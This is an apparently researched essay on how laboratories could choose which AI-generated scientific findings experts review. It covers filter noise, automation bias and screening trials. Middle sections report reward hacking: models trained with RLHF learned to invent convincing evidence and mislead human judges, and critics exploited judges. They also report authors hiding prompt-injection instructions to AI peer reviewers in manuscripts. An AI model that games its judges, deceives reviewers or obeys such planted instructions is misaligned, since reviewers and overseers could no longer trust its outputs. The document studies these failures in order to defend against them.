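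Old questions can't fully replace new experiments, because researchers tend to remember and write up the questions that had clear answers. To find out whether AI rankings beat expert choice, a laboratory would have to test hypotheses chosen by each method, plus some drawn at random from the same pool, without telling the experimenters how each was chosen. If 40% of one group's hypotheses succeeded and 20% of another's, the laboratory would need about 80 tests per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas the liver experiment had three targets in one group and two in the other.

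### Which statements should an expert check first?

Some AI systems also analyse existing data, and experts can check that work without a new experiment. Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and runs for up to 12 hours. It reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the system's code or citations. The scientists could reproduce or find support for 79.4% of them. The numbers of statements below are the ones that fit the published percentages:

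| Type of statement | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The syntheses seem like a good place to start, because reading all 19 would find 8 of the 21 errors, twice as many as reading 19 statements at random. However, the sample is small, and the true accuracy of syntheses could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

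Accounting for the time each check takes can change the order. When Mitchener and colleagues estimated how much human work Kosmos replaces, they allowed 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. If checking takes as long as doing the work, an expert would find about 0.7 errors per hour among the literature claims and 0.07 among the data analyses. Checking a synthesis would find errors faster than checking literature claims only if it took less than about 35 minutes, and faster than checking data analyses if it took less than about six hours.

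A laboratory choosing its next experiment should still give syntheses extra weight, because it would act on them. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often goes wrong by treating a statistically significant result as a scientifically important one. Errors in the statements a synthesis rests on could also contribute. If a synthesis depends on three data analyses, each with an independent 85.5% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 63%. An expert might therefore do best to pick the synthesis that would lead to an experiment and check the statements it rests on, starting with those that are quickest to check.

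A typical Kosmos report with three or four discoveries contains 75 to 100 claims. Kosmos can produce such a report overnight, but the imaginary laboratory's 50 weekly reviews wouldn't cover it. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. Before any laboratory work, they used simpler checks, such as repeating an analysis several times and looking for the same pattern in another group's data. One finding about ageing brain cells passed both checks, although the effect was smaller in the other group's data.

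### Hundreds of thousands of crystals

Materials science had this problem on a much larger scale. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures. The system predicted that about 380,000 of them were stable, meaning their atoms would not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Researchers elsewhere had already made 736 of these independently, about 0.2%.

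Those 736 compounds are good evidence that the predictions can be right. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the list, because chemists had chosen them for their own reasons, and chemists probably choose compounds that are easier to make than most.

In 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that any of GNoME's proposed compounds were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. The company stood by its paper and noted that other scientists had made hundreds of the predicted materials. Both can be right, since a crystal can be stable without being useful or interesting. GNoME's filter tested for stability, so a laboratory would need other criteria to decide which of the 380,000 to make first.

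### Robots that test the proposals

A laboratory could also respond to a long list by testing faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab for this purpose. Software plans a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and a model identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. If the recipe fails, the software tries another.

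Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and, according to its developers, made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, or 71%. At a rate of 58 compounds attempted every 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt GNoME's 380,000 stable candidates.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis of the products, then worked on a detailed critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. They argued that the automatic reading of X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, whereas in the A-Lab's predicted structures each element had its own fixed place.

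Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to the concerns about identification and novelty in a 2026 *Author Correction*. According to a summary of the correction, people re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the A-Lab's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes (41 were first announced). The other four were inconclusive. The developers also clarified that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper was first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and its title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

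The correction mostly supports the A-Lab on identification, and its success rate is still about six in ten (36 of 58 targets). The critics were largely right about novelty. The robots worked quickly, but experts took more than two years to settle what they had made. A small random audit could have revealed problems earlier. An expert who checked ten of the 40 patterns would have had a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the four doubtful ones.

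Automated laboratories could still add a lot of capacity where tests are short and their results are easy to interpret. At the A-Lab's pace, robots would run 147 experiments a week, while the imaginary laboratory's experts could review 50 proposals. If the experiments were cheap and safe, it would make sense to test many proposals without reviewing them first and save the experts' time for the results.

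Robots are better at running more tests at once than at making each one shorter. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs in their organoids, and a larger robotic system could presumably have tested hundreds. But the cells had to grow for 13 days before receiving a drug, and some measurements continued until day 31. A scientist who needs the result of one round to choose the next could complete only about a dozen rounds a year.

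Governments have begun to pay for more of this capacity. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories, according to Google DeepMind. The company also funds independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist. If they publish the failures as well as the successes, the record of Co-Scientist's results could become less selective.

Meanwhile, the supply of proposals is growing. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in five theoretical areas, and proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. The researchers found no major scientific error in the work they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Computers could check some of the proofs, but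 the laboratory proposals remained untested.

### A failed test is different from a rejection

A hypothesis can be dropped because an experiment failed or because an expert rejected it. A system that learns from its past results should treat these cases differently.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right. A good experiment would show an effect for 80% of right hypotheses and 5% of wrong ones. If it shows no effect, the chance that the hypothesis is right falls to about 2%. Now suppose an expert rejects half of the right hypotheses and 80% of the wrong ones without running an experiment. A rejection lowers the chance only to 6.5%.

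The experiment is more informative here only because it is a good one. If it used a weak drug that revealed just 40% of right hypotheses, a failure would leave a 6.6% chance that the hypothesis was right, about the same as after the expert's rejection. A failure can also be hard to interpret. Drugs that block EZH2, one of Peltz's targets, had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, but the one that Guan and colleagues tried had no effect in the organoids. Mice may differ from people in this respect, the organoids may lack something that matters, or another drug might have worked. Similarly, the A-Lab's failure to make a compound may mean that the compound is unstable or only that the recipe was wrong. Its developers thought small changes to the software would have raised the success rate.

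An expert may reject a hypothesis for reasons that no experiment would reveal, for example because the idea is old, the test would be too expensive or the answer wouldn't matter. These are good reasons not to run an experiment, but they don't make the hypothesis false. A laboratory should record the reason for each rejection and the drug, dose and cell type used in each failed test. *CytoCoScientist* reranks hypotheses when reviewed experimental results arrive. If a system like that also counted rejections as failed tests, it would learn to avoid ideas that experts dislike, including correct ones that nobody had tested.

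In 2023, for example, Penadés's team still believed that the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell. If an AI system had then suggested, correctly, that they pick up tails outside the cell, a specialist might reasonably have rejected the idea. Testing a few rejected hypotheses at random would show how often experts reject true ones.

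## How can the rule that selects findings for review be gamed?

A score that decides what experts read measures quality only as long as nothing else affects it. Selection alone can distort the score, even when nobody is trying to cheat. A developer who trains a model against the filter, a person who wants a submission to pass, or the institution that runs the routing rule can also distort it.

### High scores without any cheating

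Suppose a filter's score is a finding's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 findings scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and noise vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the finding's true quality is only about 2.3.

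More generally, if q and n are the standard deviations of quality and noise,

expected quality = score × q² / (q² + n²)

| Candidates | Noise (n, with q = 1) | Winning score | Part that is quality | Part that is noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

Selection is still worthwhile, since an average candidate has a quality of zero. But generating a thousand times as many candidates increases the noise in the winner's score as much as it increases the winner's quality. Doubling the filter's noise raises the winning score from 4.6 to 7.2 but lowers the winner's quality, so a high top score may only be the result of a poor filter.

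A laboratory that knows how noisy its filter is can use the formula to shrink the scores. Shrinking changes the order of the findings only if some kinds of finding have noisier scores than others. For example, a score of 6 with a noise of 2 shrinks to 1.2, while a score of 4 with a noise of 1 shrinks to 2 and now ranks higher.

Extra candidates can make the winner worse if the filter occasionally makes huge mistakes, because a larger search is more likely to find them. They never do if the filter's errors follow a bell curve. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the best of many computer programs. Running the programs to see which worked raised the average true score of the chosen program from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. When a learned model chose, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, although the model's own scores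 kept rising.

A language model acting as judge can fail in the same way. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. Choosing the program the judge ranked highest, instead of a random one, raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

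### Training a model against its judge

Unlike selection, training changes what the model produces. If approval earns a reward, the model learns to do whatever wins approval, including exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

The best-known test with human judges is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against a second model that imitates human ratings. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people to judge answers about long texts, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each:

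| Task and source of reward | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, general preference model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests reviewers tended to write.

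These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the texts that the questions were about, so they could reward arguments only for being plausible. The model being trained saw such short extracts that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. With the full texts, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general preference model and didn't repeat the human study. The newer model showed no reward hacking even when they reintroduced the missing-text problem, so missing text can't fully explain the original reward hacking.

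The criticism is a useful warning for laboratories, because a filter that scores hypotheses from their summaries, without the underlying data, has much the same weakness as those reward models.

Later studies found similar problems with other models and judges. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in one of the tests. Zhou trained a small model on school arithmetic problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

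Even when AI judges from three different model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted an average of 65% of the wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on such judges, reports that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. With normal reasoning, the model was right about four times in five, and the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy was only around 10 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model has the most room to exploit its judge on problems it usually gets wrong, and research questions are often of this kind.

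*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a better judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The paper used medical and science questions to compare a cheap judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a more expensive one, which agreed 92% of the time.

Even rewarding a model for real accuracy may make its remaining errors harder for people to notice, according to *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which studied models that interpret images. The paper's alternative training method limits the errors that people tend to miss. In a blinded study, people found errors more easily in the model trained this way and checked its answers faster. If this carried over to scientific findings, this training method could reduce the expert hours that each review takes.

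### Submissions written to pass

People who submit findings may want to get past an AI reviewer too, especially if its approval replaces an expert's. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results and had three OpenAI models review them. They set the cut-off so that the reviewers would accept real conference papers at about the conference's own rate of 32%. The reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, and 82% at a slightly lower cut-off. GPT-5 had no feedback from the reviewers, so a determined author might do even better.

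The AI reviewers often flagged a problem and approved the paper anyway. The model that flagged integrity concerns most often, o3, gave acceptance-level scores to 26–52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the type of fabrication. On a set of 100 papers, half of them real, prompting the reviewers to look for fabrication increased both warnings and acceptances.

Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval for any paper with an integrity warning. This would stop a high score from cancelling out a warning, but the warnings are too unreliable to save much expert time. In the best test, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. If one submission in ten were fabricated, experts would have to read about half of all submissions, and five in six warnings would be false alarms. The AI reviewers tested date from 2025 and could not run code or search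 the literature, so current systems may do better.

Presentation still affects the ratings newer models give. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract, with the science unchanged, raised Gemini 3 Flash's rating of the paper by 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally suggested rejection. It cost about a dollar per paper and was hard to tell from ordinary editing.

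In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. One excuse was that the instructions were meant to trap reviewers who used AI against the rules, but the paper rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests.

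Some authors continued to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper in November 2026 after its authors confirmed that they had inserted such instructions. Journals can use software to look for text that readers can't see, so hidden instructions should be easier to stop than a flattering abstract.

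### Sending a case to the wrong expert

A submitter can also gain by changing who reviews a finding. When the rejector in a learning-to-defer system scores two reviewers almost equally, a tiny change to the input, possibly too small for a person to notice, can reverse their order and send the case to a worse reviewer. The attacker might want a lenient reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the attacker might instead have a partner who earns a fee for every case.

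Montreuil and colleagues tested this on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with three simulated experts. Small changes to the images reduced an existing system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, or to 13.4% when the changes steered images to the weakest expert.

They also built a more robust rejector, SARD, whose training penalises large shifts in its scores when the input changes slightly. It reached 49.8% under the general attack, 64.8% under the one that favoured the weakest expert, and 67.0% on unaltered images, where it was nearly six points below the ordinary system. From these figures, SARD would be the better choice against the general attack only if attackers manipulated more than about 15% of the images.

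SARD's mathematical guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen size. Under certain technical conditions, if training brings SARD's surrogate loss close to its minimum, the worst-case loss from its routing decisions under such changes is also close to the lowest that any rejector of the same type could achieve. That lowest loss may still be high. The proof also assumes that the manipulation affects only the routing, not the answers that the model and the experts would give.

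The size of a change to a photograph is easy to limit because each pixel has a number for its brightness. Changes to a scientific claim are harder to limit in this way, since adding "not" reverses the meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet offer much protection against reworded hypotheses or proofs.

### When the operator fakes doubt

The institution that runs a routing rule can misuse it without altering any submission. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that avoids openly refusing a group of applicants by training its model to give low-confidence predictions for them, then sending them to a slow, demanding review. A research institution could similarly send an inconvenient line of work to a queue that experts rarely reach. It could also inflate its model's confidence in its own findings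 so that they skip review.

Checking a model's accuracy doesn't reveal whether it was trained to be underconfident on chosen cases. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier to give low confidence on willow trees while still assigning them to the right category. Its overall accuracy went from 83.98% to 83.92%, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Such a model is right far more often than its confidence implies. An outside auditor can detect this by testing it on cases with known answers.

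The operator may refuse to hand over the model, or may run a different one for the auditor. Confidential Guardian addresses this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to a particular model, then proves that this model produced the confidence scores on the auditor's cases and that the calibration error in every confidence group is below an agreed limit.

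The proof doesn't cover kinds of case missing from the auditor's set. In the tests, detection became less reliable as the researchers removed examples from the targeted group. Honest models are often miscalibrated, so a failed test doesn't prove bad intent. The proof can also be slow. It took less than a second per case for the simplest models but about five and a half minutes for a standard image model, so 1,000 images would take nearly four days. A large language model would take far longer. For open research questions, the auditor would also lack the known answers.

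### Paying for honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* is a payoff that is highest, on average, for people who report their true confidence. Damani and colleagues based their training reward on one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule they used to pay their programming reviewers was not proper. They chose it to discourage answers of "50%". At 100% confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. At 75%, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one earned $2. An answer of "50%" earned $2.

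A proper alternative would pay 9 × (1 − (q − c)²) dollars, where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A reviewer who is really 60% sure can expect these payments:

| Stated confidence | Wen and colleagues' rule | Proper rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $5.80 | $5.40 |
| 75% | $3.20 | $6.64 |
| 60% | not offered | $6.84 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $6.75 |

The reviewer does best by claiming certainty under the original rule and by being honest under the proper rule, where exaggerating a little is only slightly worse.

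That small margin matters when the score also determines which findings get reviewed. Suppose a laboratory accepts findings without review when the submitter claims at least 95% confidence, and a submitter whose finding has a 60% chance of being right values skipping review at $10. Claiming 95% reduces the expected payment by only 9 × 0.35², or $1.10, so the submitter gains by lying. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to raise the $9 in the formula to about $82, or to about $1,630 if it checked and paid for only one finding in 20, chosen at random. Even then, somebody with a 94% finding would lose almost nothing by claiming 95%. The laboratory also can't pay anybody until it knows whether the finding is right, which in research may take years.

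### Checks that the generator has not learned to pass

A laboratory can reserve one check that it never uses to reward or select anything. A hidden answer key served this purpose in Zhou's arithmetic experiments. If a model's pass rate rises on the ordinary filter but not on the reserve check, the laboratory should stop trusting the filter.

The reserve check must differ substantially from the filter. After Zhou trained a model to satisfy a panel of three judges, a larger judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56% before training. A reserve check also becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers discard a version of the model for failing it, they favour versions that happen to pass.

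Developers can test a filter before training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) suggests giving the filter many deliberately flawed answers and looking for those it accepts but a stricter filter rejects. This test finds only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to include.

Retraining the filter on checked results can also correct its mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* repeatedly ran the 32 programs that its learned model rated highest and retrained the model on the results. The true score of the model's choices was 0.306, about double the 0.154 achieved when the model was left unchanged. Correcting a filter is harder when each result takes an expert two hours to check. The scorer in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needed 4,096 checked answers before training began, and the imaginary laboratory would need 82 weeks to review that many.

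Another common precaution is to separate the generator from the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review each result from their research agents. This keeps the checker from continuing the generator's line of thought, but the two can still share blind spots. Zhou found a more effective way to make the checker independent. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This method requires a checker that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, such as a number, so it does not suit a new theory of a disease, which meets neither condition.

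A second model can instead argue against the generator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the model was rewarded only for the judge's approval, it soon learned to exploit the judge. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the true answers.

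But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won nearly every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues set a word limit. The limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining subtle errors, which most need expert review.

Random audits don't depend on another model's judgement, and if a laboratory draws the findings after their scores are final, nobody can tailor a submission to avoid being read. But with ten audits a week among 960 unread findings, a fake has about a 1% chance of reaching an expert, so the penalty would have to be severe to deter deliberate fabrication. Experts may also miss errors if a model's training has made its mistakes more convincing, so some audits should include extra time or a repeat of the experiment.

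## Do experts still catch errors in a queue sorted by a machine?

Most of the calculations so far assume an expert has a fixed chance of noticing an error, such as 80% or 90%. But that chance depends partly on the routing rule, which affects how often experts see errors, what they know of the machine's opinion and how many cases they read in a row. In the imaginary laboratory, 40% of the 50 findings that experts review each week are wrong. About 7% would be wrong in a random audit of the unread findings, and only 2% in the group the system is most confident about. The same expert might have quite a different chance of noticing an error in each of these groups.

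Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists look for cancer in X-ray images called mammograms. Medical records later show which women had the disease, so researchers can count the cancers that radiologists missed.

### When errors are rare

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists suggest that this *low-prevalence effect* occurs because people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

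The effect also seems to occur in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the radiologists' cases, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible.

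The two readings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their reading. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers than in the first.

Radiologists in a Japanese experiment did not miss a larger share of rare lesions than of common ones. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) asked ten radiologists to look for three kinds of lesion in 2,000 lung images. The radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers, which appeared in 2% of the images, and 4.3% of the usually harmless lesions, which appeared in 40% of the images. The task was easy because each kind of lesion had its own shade and stood out from the blood vessels. Half the images contained a lesion of some kind, so the radiologists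 had good reason to keep searching. They may also have paid more attention to the lesions that could kill a patient.

The effect is therefore most likely when errors are both rare and hard to see, as in an audit of findings that a machine has rated safe. If the laboratory's experts missed 30% of the errors in such an audit, they would report an error rate of about 4.8% when the true rate was 6.9%, and the unread findings would look safer than they are.

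A queue full of errors creates the opposite problem. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 old mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer. They did not tell the radiologists how common cancer was. The radiologists read the set once without AI and again, at least six weeks later, with an AI system's scores and marks on the images:

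| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled for tests | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

Without AI, the study's readers found far more of the cancers than the original readers had, but they also wanted to recall a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually noticed that cancer was common and became more willing to report it.

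The last column, which follows from the other two, separates that readiness from skill. Signal detection theory measures how well a reader can tell two kinds of case apart as

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy women recalled)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who merely becomes more suspicious finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, and d′ stays the same. Here it fell from 2.4 to 1.3, so the study's readers were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. One likely reason is that they could not see earlier images or the patient's history, which the original readers had.

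In the laboratory's queue, 30 of the 50 findings are correct. Experts who wrongly rejected a third of those 30 would discard ten correct findings a week, compared with fewer than one at the original screeners' rate. A laboratory using a routing rule that concentrates errors can therefore lose some discoveries, even when its experts catch more of the mistakes.

### When the machine's verdict is on the screen

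*Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested classification in view. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. In another trial covered by the review, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in using AI.

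The harm was much smaller in a study of people reading ordinary X-rays. According to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, seeing the AI's feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the loss was 9.6 points. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, its help raises average accuracy when

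13.4 × a > 4.8 × (1 − a)

This holds whenever the AI is right more than 26% of the time, or more than 42% using the students' figures, so almost any useful system would exceed both thresholds.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well experts catch the AI's mistakes, because it can improve even when experts do worse on the wrong findings that the AI presents with high confidence.

In the Swedish rereading, the AI's verdicts improved the radiologists' d′ but led them to miss more cancers. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The researchers used a cut-off from an earlier study, at which the AI raised false alarms as often as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Seeing the AI's verdicts moved the readers towards that cut-off. Whether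 this was an improvement depends on how many false alarms are worth one missed cancer. A laboratory that displays an AI score next to each finding should likewise expect its experts to drift towards the AI's cut-off, so it should choose that cut-off as carefully as it would its own.

Relying on AI may also weaken people's unaided skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results from before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

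### Long sessions and long shifts

The largest study of working professionals did not find that people miss more the longer they watch. Psychologists have expected such a decline since the Second World War, when radar operators' detection rates dropped after 30 to 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues built a similar decline into the simulated experts of their FALCON system.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who had read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The share of women in whom they detected cancer did not fall as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. They also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer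 false alarms.

In half of the trial that supplied the data, the second reader went through each batch backwards. Both readers still recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases does not explain the decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers become less willing to report cancer over a session, but that in England this mostly removes recalls based on very faint signs.

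The same change could do harm where readers are already reluctant to recall women. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases of a session, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. That is about 50 fewer false alarms for every one fewer cancer detected.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening services should let experts choose how long to work in each session instead of imposing a limit. A small study of airport security supports this conclusion, since screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many fake weapons as those who stopped after 20 minutes. But people in both studies could stop when they felt tired, so the results are weak evidence about experts who have to clear a backlog by a deadline.

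Errors do seem to increase over a long working day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Other readers later found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. In a separate analysis of 2.9 million examinations, serious discrepancies became more common with longer shifts and heavier workloads. A laboratory whose experts do four two-hour reviews a day should probably worry more about fatigue in the fourth review than about breaks during the first.

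### The Swedish screening trial

All these effects act at once when a hospital adopts AI, and the benefits may outweigh the harms. MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested this directly. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the system also helped them detect suspicious areas. The AI group had 44.2% fewer readings, little more than one per scan.

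The researchers' main concern was *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

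The trial had to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this requirement. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

With about 53,000 women in each group, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So many of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years, and some might never have caused illness. Finding them early may still save lives, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

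Other screening studies also found no drop in cancer detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In another study, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The review advises against averaging these results because each study used AI differently.

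In mammography, AI help seems to offset any loss of accuracy from automation bias and the low-prevalence effect. MASAI cannot separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of the detection support. Every scan in MASAI was also read at least once, whereas the imaginary laboratory leaves 95% of its findings unread. The closest equivalent to MASAI in science is to have one reviewer check every finding and then a second reviewer check the riskier ones.

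### From scans to proofs and papers

Breast screening has advantages that most research lacks. Radiologists know what they are looking for, and the cancers they miss usually become apparent within a few years. A referee might have to notice a false lemma, a misused definition or a result that somebody published decades ago, and a mistake the referee misses may never be found. English screening readers must also examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they have far more practice at one task than any reviewer of AI-written proofs.

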